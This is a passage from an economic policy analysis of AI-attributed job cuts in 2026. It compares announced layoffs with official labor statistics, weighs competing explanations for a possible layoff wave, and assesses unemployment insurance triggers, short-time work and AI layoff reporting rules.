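Technology companies announced 38,242 job cuts in May 2026, according to CME Group (2026), but only 6,949 in November, 44% fewer than a year earlier. They still announced 178,450 cuts in the first eleven months of the year, 16% more than in the same period of 2025 and the most of any industry.

### Announced cuts beside ordinary layoffs

All of these numbers are small compared with ordinary layoffs. US employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October, according to Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, more than 1,200 for every AI-attributed cut. Even if all the AI-attributed cuts announced in May, the record month, had taken effect at once, they would have equaled only about 2.4% of the 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month. A wave across the whole economy, as defined earlier, would need about 800,000 extra layoffs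 a month, roughly 20 times May's AI-attributed total.

Officially recorded layoffs fell while job cuts attributed to AI were rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) put layoffs and discharges at 1.9 million in October 2025, and a year later they were about 330,000 lower. Over the same year, hiring rose from 5.1 million to the 5.4 million reported in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The Bureau revises its first estimates, but a revision would have to be very large to show a wave of layoffs instead of a fall.

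There is little sign of a wave of office layoffs hidden within the national total. Finance and insurance firms had 162,000 more job openings in October than in September, and professional and business services had 108,000 more, according to Irwin. Together they gained more openings than the whole economy, which gained 214,000. Not every opening leads to a hire, and figures for a single industry vary a lot from month to month. Still, firms about to replace much of their office staff would have little reason to advertise so many jobs.

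The November jobs report was weaker, though mostly in fields where AI does little of the work. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. The government also lowered its estimates of job growth for September and October by a combined 78,000, cutting the average for the first ten months of the year from about 86,000 jobs a month to 78,000.

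Unemployment fell to 4% because about 178,000 people left the labor force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", since employers cannot add many jobs when few people are looking for work. But a shrinking labor force can also hide job losses, because people who lose a job and stop looking for another do not count as unemployed. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year, less than inflation of about 3.7%.

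Meanwhile, AI investment was creating jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment connected with data centers has grown by 319,000 since 2022 beyond the general trend in construction (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The bank counts 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the construction jobs end when the data centers are finished and few laid-off marketers could do them. But the added jobs help explain how some office workers could lose their jobs to AI without national unemployment rising.

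### Block and the companies that cut after it

Block's cut of about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, which investors welcomed, came before most of that year's AI-attributed cuts. Dorsey said the company was not in trouble and that smaller teams could do more with AI tools, but he conceded that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 and more than 10,000 before the layoffs, so even afterward it was over 50% larger than in 2019. Some of the 4,000 would probably have lost their jobs without AI.

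If Block was correcting for overhiring, its layoffs are a poor example of AI displacing workers but a fairly good example of delayed job cuts. On that reading, the company kept surplus staff for several years, then dismissed them all at once when it could cite AI, an explanation investors liked. But it had already made smaller cuts in 2024 and 2025, so it had not been avoiding layoffs entirely.

The months after Block's announcement looked like the start of a wave. Employers announced 48,307 cuts in February, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. The monthly total rose to about 61,000 in March, 83,387 in April and 97,006 in May. AI was the most common stated reason in March, with 15,341 cuts, and again in May. Snap and Atlassian were among the technology companies that blamed AI for large cuts, according to 中财网's Chinese news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*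 (2026).

The increase then stopped, and in June and July employers announced an average of fewer than 40,000 cuts a month, which was below February's total. In the imitation example, once layoffs pass the tipping point, each round makes the next more attractive until every firm has cut. But in 2026 layoffs declined even though most employers had announced no AI layoffs.

Imitation could still have played a part if it was confined to technology. In Granovetter's terms, technology executives may have had low thresholds, needing only a few examples before they cut jobs, while executives elsewhere needed to see many more companies do so. Layoffs would then have spread among technology companies but not to other industries. The figures for May fit this, with 38,579 AI-attributed cuts and 38,242 cuts at technology companies, most of which were probably the same jobs.

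But technology companies also had their own reasons to cut jobs in the same few months. AI is especially good at writing software, a large part of their work, and many were spending heavily on AI. Snap and Atlassian might have cut jobs even if Block had kept everyone. To show that they copied Block, researchers would need evidence that they cut earlier or more deeply than their own results and experience with AI justified.

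### Was AI the reason?

The reasons employers give for cutting jobs are unreliable. In January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, because output per worker should then have been growing faster. The firm suspected that some employers were presenting ordinary layoffs, caused by weak demand or past overhiring, as good news for investors by attributing them to AI.

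The productivity argument is strong evidence against mass replacement, but only weak evidence against cuts as small as those employers have announced. The 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 equal about 0.1% of US jobs. Even if AI had taken over all of that work with no loss of output, output per worker would have risen by only about 0.1%, too little to notice in national statistics.

The reasons employers gave for job cuts add support to the suspicion that they relabeled some of them. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers attributed 314,729 cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency (the Trump administration's cost-cutting project) and its knock-on effects, according to Blumenfeld. Excluding those, cuts for reasons other than AI fell by about 251,000, or 31%, from that period to the same months of 2026, while AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000. Some employers may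 have blamed AI in 2026 for cuts they would have blamed on costs or restructuring a year earlier. But the figures would look the same if the other causes had faded while AI actually replaced more people.

Changes in how employers described layoffs cannot explain most of the fall in AI-attributed cuts after May. Chief executives had become more careful about linking AI to layoffs, so some may have stopped mentioning it even when it was the reason. But a change of wording would not have reduced the total number of cuts, which fell by about 53,000 between May and October. AI-attributed cuts accounted for 70% of that fall. Meanwhile, use of AI was still growing. It had reached 25% of US workplaces by Goldman's latest count, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. The number of cuts that employers blame on AI evidently does not track how many employers use it.

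A company can also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger said in April that even where AI was not replacing individual jobs, it was taking "the money for those roles", as Lichtenberg reports. Suppose a company dismisses 1,000 people who each cost it $200,000 a year. That frees $200 million for chips and data centers, even if no AI system can do their work. Their colleagues may have to take over the work, or the company may drop their projects. These people lost their jobs because of AI spending, but AI did not displace them in the sense used here.

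Challenger counts cuts that pay for AI together with cuts that replace people with AI, though the two may follow different timing. Cuts that pay for AI depend on investment budgets, which Goldman expects to exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. Those cuts could end abruptly if companies stopped building data centers. Companies would have more reason to replace people with AI as the technology improved.

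Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests that an AI plan looks much like plain cost cutting when the employer cannot say which work it redesigns. P&G was fairly specific, naming a part of the business, a range and a date. But automating a supply chain may involve robots and ordinary software as well as the kind of AI that writes text and code. In the same article, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, said that labor data did not show AI replacing workers en masse.

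Employers' announcements can also understate the role of AI, because Goldman's figure of 208,000 leaves out attrition and reduced hiring. The bank's model estimated that, as of June, AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net of about 11,000 jobs a month. The similarity to Challenger's 2026 average of 13,000 AI-attributed cuts a month means little, because the model is meant to measure changes in employment from any source, including reduced hiring, while Challenger counts planned cuts, some of which will take years.

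Goldman finds the clearest losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Wilkins (2026) cautions against blaming AI alone even in these fields, because there is little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive (*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

Surveys by companies with something to sell are even weaker evidence. In November the website ResumeTemplates.com found that 56% of the US managers it polled expected their employers to cut staff in early 2027 (21% said definitely and 35% probably), according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). By comparison, large US firms made substantial layoffs in only 13% of years in Guenzel and colleagues' records. The poll may count the loss of a few jobs as a cut, and many managers have no say in their company's plans. A site that helps people apply for jobs also benefits from publicity about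 layoffs.

### What naming AI reveals about stigma

Even a false claim that AI caused a layoff is evidence about stigma. Suppose a company has to cut 500 jobs because sales are weak. If people strongly condemned employers for replacing workers with machines, the company would do better to blame sales, or at least not mention AI. If it blames AI anyway, it must expect that explanation to do it less harm. So if Oxford Economics is right to suspect that companies do this, that is evidence against a heavy stigma on AI layoffs, at least among investors.

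The growth in job cuts attributed to AI suggests that employers became more comfortable citing it as a reason. Challenger has linked 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, only about 17,000 of them in 2023 and 2024. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from 5% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21% in the same months of 2026. Some of the increase reflects better AI, but employers that feared a scandal could have used the technology without mentioning it.

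Layoffs stayed rare even as the stigma declined, which suggests that stigma had not been preventing many of them. The simplest explanation is that few employers had many workers whom AI could already replace.

However, stigma may have faded only in some industries. The employers that named AI most often were technology companies, whose customers and recruits may expect them to. A hospital or a local bank might face a much worse reaction. November's announcements by P&G and Allstate would therefore matter more than their size suggests if other consumer goods companies and insurers soon followed, but one month is too short to show whether they will.

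### When companies change their minds

Some employers have regretted replacing people with AI. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, and admitted it still needed the workers. Klarna, which had praised its AI assistant for doing the work of hundreds of customer service agents, began recruiting human agents again that year. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality.

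Reversals like these would fit a mistaken information cascade, in which managers copied other companies despite poor results from their own trials. Job cuts attributed to AI also fell by 97% between May and October 2026, roughly as we would expect if such a cascade had broken.

Neither company is a good example of a cascade, though. Klarna was one of the first to use AI this way and relied on its own experience. The Australian bank seems to have misjudged its own call center. An employer can overestimate AI without copying anyone, and a company that cut too deeply and used AI as an excuse would also have to hire again.

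Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing companies that cut jobs early with those that followed. If the cuts were a mistaken cascade, the followers should reverse theirs more often, because they relied less on their own trials, and should do so soon after a well-known failure. If employers misjudged their own needs, both groups should reverse their cuts about equally often and at scattered times.

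No official statistic covers rehiring after AI cuts. The government's hiring survey does not record whether a new employee fills a job that the firm had tried to give to AI, and a company can refill the job under another title, through a contractor or in another country. It is also too early to judge the cuts of 2026. If companies rehire 12 to 18 months after a layoff, as Pfeffer believes, Block would rehire between February and August 2027, and the companies that cut jobs in May between May and November 2027.

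### How the four positions fare

The gradual view fits the record best. Official layoffs fell, and the losses in exposed occupations came mainly from employers hiring fewer young workers. A dramatic announcement can also follow a slow decline, as it did in insurance. *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurers had already reduced employment for 13 months in a row by November 2026, when they announced their record number of cuts. The swings in cuts attributed to AI look less gradual, but a few large companies can cause such swings by choosing when to announce their plans.

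This supports the gradual view only modestly, because the stigma and recession arguments also predict a calm period before any wave. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects a recession to bring the layoffs, and thinks the present market, in which employers hire and fire few people, will last another year. Skeptics quoted there reply that bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If so, employers still have a reason to keep someone whose job AI can do, and some surplus workers might keep their jobs even in a recession.

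The stigma and imitation argument matched its own predictions least well. It correctly implied that a prominent first layoff would make others more likely, and announced cuts rose for three months after Block's. But it also implied that as layoffs accumulated, they would encourage more, and they instead became rarer. Its defenders can say that too few companies outside technology took part in the first round. Their case would be stronger if they could specify in advance how many layoffs would be enough to encourage more.

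There was no recession and no wave of layoffs, which is weak evidence for the recession argument. Employers' stated reasons for cuts support it slightly more. Market and economic conditions were the most common reason in each of the three months to November, and for 2026 as a whole they have overtaken AI. The insurance record is weak evidence against the argument, because the earlier peak came during a financial crisis and this one came with unemployment at 4%.

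There is little sign yet of sudden job losses at companies that have lost customers to AI-based rivals. Block, P&G and Allstate all said they were changing how they themselves worked, and none is a clear case of losing customers this way. Such job losses would be hard to identify in Challenger's figures, because a company that lost its customers might attribute its cuts to falling sales or simply close. Employers attributed 14,546 cuts to closings in May alone, and the count does not show how many of those workplaces had lost business to firms that used AI.

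The fall in AI-related shares since October 2026 makes later job cuts harder to interpret because it affects many companies' financing, investment plans and customers at once. A technology company that lays people off in early 2027 and cites AI as the reason might be replacing them with AI, following its rivals, or saving cash because investors will no longer pay for its data centers. November's figures already have this problem, since employers attributed 25,107 cuts to market and economic conditions, slightly more than to AI. Cuts at companies that depend less on AI financing, such as insurers, should be easier to interpret, especially where sales are steady and the employer can name the work AI has taken over.

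## What this means for forecasts and for the timing of policy

Calm labor statistics are weak evidence against a wave of layoffs, because they would also be calm before a wave began. Suppose the probability of a year without a sharp rise in layoffs is 0.9 if job losses will be gradual and 0.8 if they will come in a wave. (The first figure is below 1 because an ordinary recession could also raise layoffs.) Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after one quiet year, put the probability of a wave at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%. After five quiet years it would be 36%, and after ten, 24%.

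Those figures assume that the chance of a wave is the same every year. If firms are postponing cuts, that chance should grow as the postponed cuts accumulate, so a quiet year can raise the risk for the next one. Suppose that under the wave view the chance of a sharp rise in layoffs is 20% in the first year and 30% in the second, while under the gradual view it stays at 10%. If the two views start out equally likely, the overall chance for the first year is 15%. After a quiet year, the wave view is slightly less likely, but the overall chance for the second year is 19%.

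Evidence is more useful for choosing between the two views when they disagree about how likely it is. One example is the growth in jobs for experienced workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. If growth that strong had a probability of 0.6 under the gradual view and 0.3 under the wave view, it would lower the probability of the wave view from 50% to 33%, about as much as six years without a wave of layoffs would. Those probabilities are guesses, but evidence about surplus staff can be as informative as several years of layoff counts.

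### Why the date is hard to predict

Even a forecaster who knew that firms imitate one another would struggle to say when a wave of layoffs would come. In the earlier example, where the stigma disappears once every firm has cut jobs, three-quarters of firms cut in a rush once the saving from AI, s, passes 0.5625. That tipping point depends on the lowest stigma cost at any firm, m, which was 0.5. If stigma costs are spread evenly from m to m + 1, the tipping point is ((1 + m)/2)², or 0.49 if m is 0.4 and 0.64 if m is 0.6.

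Suppose s is now 0.3. If m is 0.4 and s rises by 0.1 a quarter, the tipping point is about six months away. If m is 0.6 and s rises by 0.025 a quarter, it is more than three years away. Layoff records can't distinguish these cases because no firm has cut jobs yet in either one.

A survey of managers would have to be extremely precise to help forecast layoffs. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, the number of rioters jumps once the standard deviation of people's thresholds passes about 12.2. An estimate of 12.2 from a survey of 400 people would have a margin of error of about 0.85 either way, which is too wide to tell whether the true value is above or below that point. Managers also may not know their own thresholds, and the thresholds fall as AI improves.

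An advance in AI could also set off sudden layoffs by itself. Tawil suggests that people who expect slow adoption may be right at first, until a research breakthrough removes the main obstacles and the change becomes abrupt. For all these reasons, it is more realistic for forecasters to give a yearly probability of a wave of layoffs, and revise it as signals come in, than to predict a date.

### What published forecasts leave out

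*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. One question was about the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

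| AI progress by 2030 | Rate in 2030 | Rate in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| No scenario assumed | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Rapid | 59.3% | 55.0% |

The economists gave a 14% probability to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in that scenario.

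These forecasts give levels at two dates but not the path between them, so an economist who expected a steady decline could have given the same answer as one who expected a sudden drop. The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios in 2030 is 2.2 percentage points, or about 6 million people. If they left the labor force at a steady pace over four years, that would be about 125,000 a month. If they all left within two quarters, it would be about a million a month. Leaving the labor force is not the same as being laid off, but a wave of layoffs across the whole economy would take about 800,000 extra layoffs a month.

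The pandemic shows how much a forecast of this kind can miss. Labor force participation fell from 63.3% in February 2020 to 60.1% in April and later recovered most of the loss. Someone in 2019 could have correctly predicted the rate for January 2025 without foreseeing that millions of people would leave the labor force in those two months. The measure is also slow to reflect layoffs, because people who lose a job and look for another still count as part of the labor force.

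The respondents allowed for extreme outcomes. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts gave about a 14% chance of a participation rate below 45% in 2050. But their most common reason for expecting modest economic effects was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Their central forecasts therefore rest on the gradual view and aren't independent evidence for it. They expected unemployment of about 5% in 2030, or about 6% in the rapid scenario, far below Amodei's 10% to 20%.

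Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better scores on AI tests would therefore do little to settle their disagreement. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and it closed in February 2026, so the answers don't reflect AI progress or layoffs since then.

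Goldman's forecast is more useful for timing because it ties the layoffs to a specific event, a recession. Forecasters could also estimate the chance of a sudden wave of layoffs directly. For example, what is the chance that, over some two consecutive quarters before 2030, layoffs in finance, insurance and professional services will average at least 50% above their level in the previous two years? Tawil suggests that public forecasting platforms run contests on measures of AI's effect on work, and this question would suit one.

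### Signals that would come before a wave

A backlog of layoffs wouldn't raise output per worker. Suppose 100 people produce 1,000 units a month, and AI lets 80 people do the same work. If the firm keeps all 100 and still sells 1,000 units, output per worker stays at 10. If it sells 1,250 units with the same 100 people, output per worker rises to 12.5 and nobody is surplus. Rising output per worker without layoffs therefore supports the gradual view, in which firms use AI to grow without hiring. It would also show that AI can do the work, so if sales fell back to 1,000 units, the firm would have 20 more people than it needed.

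The sign of a backlog would be AI saving a lot of time on individual tasks while output per worker stays flat. But this can also happen when firms haven't yet learned to use a technology. SIEPR notes that firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic gains came only in the late 1990s, after firms had retrained staff and reorganized.

The stigma and recession arguments would both be stronger if many managers said they employ more people than they would need starting over with today's AI. So far, according to SIEPR, human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring, which fits the gradual view. Even widespread surplus staff would not prove that a wave of layoffs was coming. Japanese firms had a large surplus in the 1990s, but they spread their job cuts over several years and made few layoffs.

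The strongest evidence for the imitation argument would be job cuts at large, respected companies with healthy sales, the kind that waited longest to cut jobs in Japan. An analyst could list 20 employers known for avoiding layoffs and count how many lay off workers each year while their sales are growing. If the number rose from one to five, and those employers' closest competitors also cut jobs within a few quarters, imitation would be a plausible cause. The same layoffs would support the competition argument if the companies had lost customers to AI-based rivals, or the recession argument if sales had fallen across the industry.

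Share prices would give the earliest signal, since investors react within days. If shares rise after AI layoffs at one company after another, other boards have more reason to consider layoffs of their own. That would support the imitation argument, especially if shares had fallen after similar layoffs a few years before. A single jump like Block's is weak evidence. For the competition argument, the more useful evidence is how established companies' shares move when an AI-based rival cuts its prices or wins a large customer. A sharp fall would mean investors expect the rival to take business quickly.

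Unemployment in exposed occupations is a worse early signal, because it rises only after people have lost their jobs. SIEPR finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

Better data would make several of these signals easier to read. Tawil points out that the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI but not how much. Tawil wants the Department of Labor to explore working with AI developers and payroll companies to publish more detailed figures. Researchers could then look for firms whose use of AI had grown tenfold while their sales and staff had stayed the same, and ask them about a backlog.

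### Help that starts automatically

A government can pass a law before a wave of layoffs and have it take effect when some measure crosses a set level, or it can wait and legislate afterward. In recent downturns Congress "scrambled" to create emergency unemployment programs, according to *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, published by NELP, an advocacy group for workers. The 2007–09 recession began in December 2007, but Congress didn't extend unemployment benefits until the end of June 2008. In March 2020 it responded to the pandemic within weeks. A wave of office layoffs would probably be less obvious than a pandemic, at least at first, so 2008 may be the better guide to how quickly Congress would act.

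In October 2026, four Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden proposed a law to take effect before the next crisis (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Unemployment benefits, which now last up to 26 weeks, could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). An earlier bill with lower triggers would have added 13 weeks of benefits when unemployment averaged at least 5.5% over three months, in a state or nationally, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025). A national three-month average at least 0.5 points above its lowest level of the previous 12 months would also have triggered the extra weeks.

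Whether these triggers would work in an AI wave depends on the size of the wave. Suppose unemployment starts at 4%, as in November 2026, and employers lay off an extra 800,000 people a month for six months, which is the least that would count as an economy-wide wave. If none of those people found work or stopped looking, unemployment would rise by almost half a percentage point a month and end at about 6.9%.

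| Trigger | When the wave would set it off |
|---|---|
| Three-month average 0.5 points above its 12-month low | Third month |
| Three-month average of 5.5% | Fifth month |
| Unemployment of 8.5% | Never |

In practice, many people who lost their jobs would find other work or stop looking, so the triggers would be met later or not at all. A wave confined to finance and professional services would raise national unemployment even less. The 8.5% trigger is therefore too high for the kind of wave this argument implies, although the Wyden bill also revises the triggers for shorter extensions.

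Extended benefits can start a few months into a wave of layoffs and still come in time. Someone laid off in the first month can usually draw regular benefits for about six months, so an extension in the fifth month would start before those run out. Congress would have roughly the same six months to pass an emergency law, so the main advantage of the automatic trigger is that help doesn't depend on Congress agreeing.

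Preparation takes time too. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), the Wyden bill, would make many improvements to regular benefits only from January 2028, unless a state changed its rules sooner. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so if the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would replace a smaller share of pay for well-paid office workers than for others. It sets the weekly benefit at 75% of a person's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to a maximum that each state must set at two-thirds of its average wage or higher. In a state that chose the lowest allowed maximum, someone who had earned twice the average wage would get a third of their former pay. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that widespread job losses would require other responses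 as well.

A trigger based on unemployment also misses people who have stopped looking for work, and regular benefits don't cover people who never got a first job. The bill addresses part of this problem with an allowance for jobseekers without regular benefits, including gig workers.

#### Why a trigger shouldn't depend on AI

OpenAI has suggested safety nets that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes a set threshold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. That disruption is hard to measure. Suppose Congress had set the threshold at 10,000 AI-attributed job cuts a month in Challenger's count. Although layoffs in official data fell over the year, the program would have been on in May 2026, off in October and on again in November, mostly because of one company's plans for the next four years.

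If help were limited to people who lost their jobs to AI, a claims office would have to decide whether AI, weak sales or past overhiring had caused each layoff, which the employer may not know. Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick want Congress to expand programs for all displaced workers instead, according to the Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favors stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason.

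### Paying firms to cut hours instead of jobs

Under short-time work, a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of laying off some staff, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. These schemes can grow quickly if the law is already in place. Germany had one long before the pandemic, and by April 2020 about 6 million people were on it. The Wyden bill has a section on the American version, short-time compensation.

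Short-time work subsidies suit a slump because firms need the hours again afterwards. Work that AI has taken over won't come back, so the most a subsidy can do is give firms time to shrink through attrition. If a firm of 1,000 people has 100 too many and 1% of staff leave each month, everyone could work 10% fewer hours at first, and the surplus would be gone after ten or eleven months without a layoff. A firm with 300 too many would need almost three years. During that time, the government would be paying people to stay in jobs with no future when growing firms might have hired them. Limiting the subsidy to a year would help firms with a small surplus without supporting those with a large one for long.

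If layoffs spread by imitation, the scheme could also help people at firms that never use it, since every layoff it prevents leaves other managers with one fewer example to follow. But it might also pay firms to keep staff they would have kept anyway. A company that keeps surplus staff because it fears bad publicity currently pays their full wages, and would gladly let the scheme cover part of them.

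### Notice and reporting rules

Advance notice delays layoffs more than it reduces them. At a turnover rate of 12% a year, only about 2% of a firm's staff would leave during the 60 days of notice that federal law requires. The notice does give workers time to look for another job and state agencies time to prepare for claims.

Some states now also ask employers whether AI is behind a layoff. New York added the question to its notice form in 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that more than a year later, no employer had filed a notice citing AI. New York has about 6% of US jobs, so it would have about 8,500 of the AI-attributed cuts in Challenger's count for 2026 if they were spread evenly. Some of those cuts would be too small to require a notice, and others may be years away. Employers may also be more willing to cite AI to investors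 than on a government form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said the checkbox won't accomplish much without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

New York's legislature has since passed a broader bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Connecticut began asking about AI in layoff notices in October 2026. From July 2027, California will require employers to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and the state will publish a summary every quarter.

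No federal rule yet requires reporting of AI-related layoffs. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on November 5, 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, and the figures would go into a public report, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, and in early December Giella still listed the proposal among bills before Congress. It too will lapse in January unless it passes. Sara Jacobs, one of its House sponsors, said it would cover changes in hiring as well as layoffs. That would make it much more useful, since so many of the losses seem to come from reduced hiring.

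Public reporting might speed up imitation. A list of companies that had replaced staff with AI would show managers how many competitors had already done it, and companies that joined the list later would attract less blame than the first. Publishing industry totals after a delay of at least a quarter would reduce that risk, and so would publishing results. In the cascade model, managers go wrong because they can see other firms' decisions but not the evidence behind them. If companies had to report a year later how many of the jobs they had refilled, managers could learn from failed replacements as well as from announcements.

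Restricting layoffs directly could backfire in two ways. Firms hire fewer people when they can't easily dismiss them, as in Fofanah's simulation, so the losses would fall on people looking for work. If Congress announced a restriction a year ahead, every firm with surplus staff would have a reason to cut jobs before it took effect, which might cause the wave of layoffs it was meant to prevent. A tax on automated jobs could similarly make firms rush to automate if it applied only to jobs automated after a certain date.

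### When preparation is worth the cost

Suppose a standby scheme costs $2 billion a year and would avert $40 billion in losses if a wave came. On average, it saves more than it costs if the yearly chance of a wave is above 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. Suppose also that someone gives the wave view a 25% chance of being right and thinks that, if it is right, the chance of a wave each year is 20%. Their overall estimate of the yearly chance is then 25% × 20%, or 5%, so they would expect the scheme to break even.

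The benefit of a standby scheme depends on what the government would do without one. If Congress could pass an emergency law that averted $25 billion of the losses, having the scheme ready would avert only another $15 billion, and the yearly chance of a wave would have to be above 13% for the scheme to be worth its cost. But a lot of preparation is cheap. If writing triggers into law and updating states' computer systems cost $200 million a year and averted the same $15 billion, that work would be worth its cost at any yearly chance above about 1.3%.

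False alarms add to the cost. If one came every five years and cost $3 billion, the $2 billion scheme would cost $2.6 billion a year, and the original break-even point would rise from 5% to 6.5%. Triggers based on small rises in unemployment do give false alarms. In July 2024, unemployment as first reported was far enough above its low to meet the 0.5-point test in the 2025 bill, but no recession followed. A false alarm that extends unemployment benefits costs fairly little, because only people who have used up their regular benefits can draw the extra weeks, and there are fewer of them when jobs are easy to find. A false alarm that started subsidies for thousands of firms would cost more.

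*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses doesn't excuse failing to help workers now. The arithmetic supports acting now on measures that are cheap or would be useful even without a wave of layoffs, but it doesn't justify every program that would help during one.

### Which measures suit which view

A government that doesn't know which of the four positions is right can still compare how its options would do under each.

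| Measure | Gradual | Stigma and imitation | Recession | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Unemployment may never reach the trigger | Useful | Most useful | Useful |
| Allowance for jobseekers without regular benefits | Most useful, since new entrants lose most | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Short-time work | Rarely necessary | Useful if the surplus is small | Most useful | Little use, since lost customers may not return |
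| Advance notice | Little use, with few layoffs | Gives two months' warning | Employers may give less warning | Failing firms may give less warning |
| Reports on AI and jobs | Useful if they cover hiring | Useful, but may encourage imitation | Useful | May miss firms that close |

The jobseeker's allowance is the most useful policy whichever view is right, because it needs no trigger and is paid regardless of how a job disappeared or whether the person ever had one. Reporting also has some value under every view, provided it covers hiring and the government publishes it carefully. Longer benefits are a sensible addition because they cost little in years when unemployment stays low.

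Wage insurance also does well under all four views. When people lose a job and take one that pays less, it covers part of the difference. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of a federal wage insurance program for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The program shortened unemployment by an average of 1.26 quarters, raised people's total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. Wage insurance might help less in a wave of layoffs, when thousands of people with similar skills would be applying for the same jobs.

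Tawil recommends testing wage insurance and training now in occupations that are likely to shrink even if AI spreads slowly, such as customer service. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 71.8% of economists supported retraining, compared with 37.4% for a universal basic income and 13.7% for a job guarantee. But training takes months or years, and its designers have to guess which jobs will still need people when it ends. That guess is easier when jobs disappear gradually. In a wave of layoffs, people would need an income first, and a pilot that had already run for a few years would at least show which courses had led to work.
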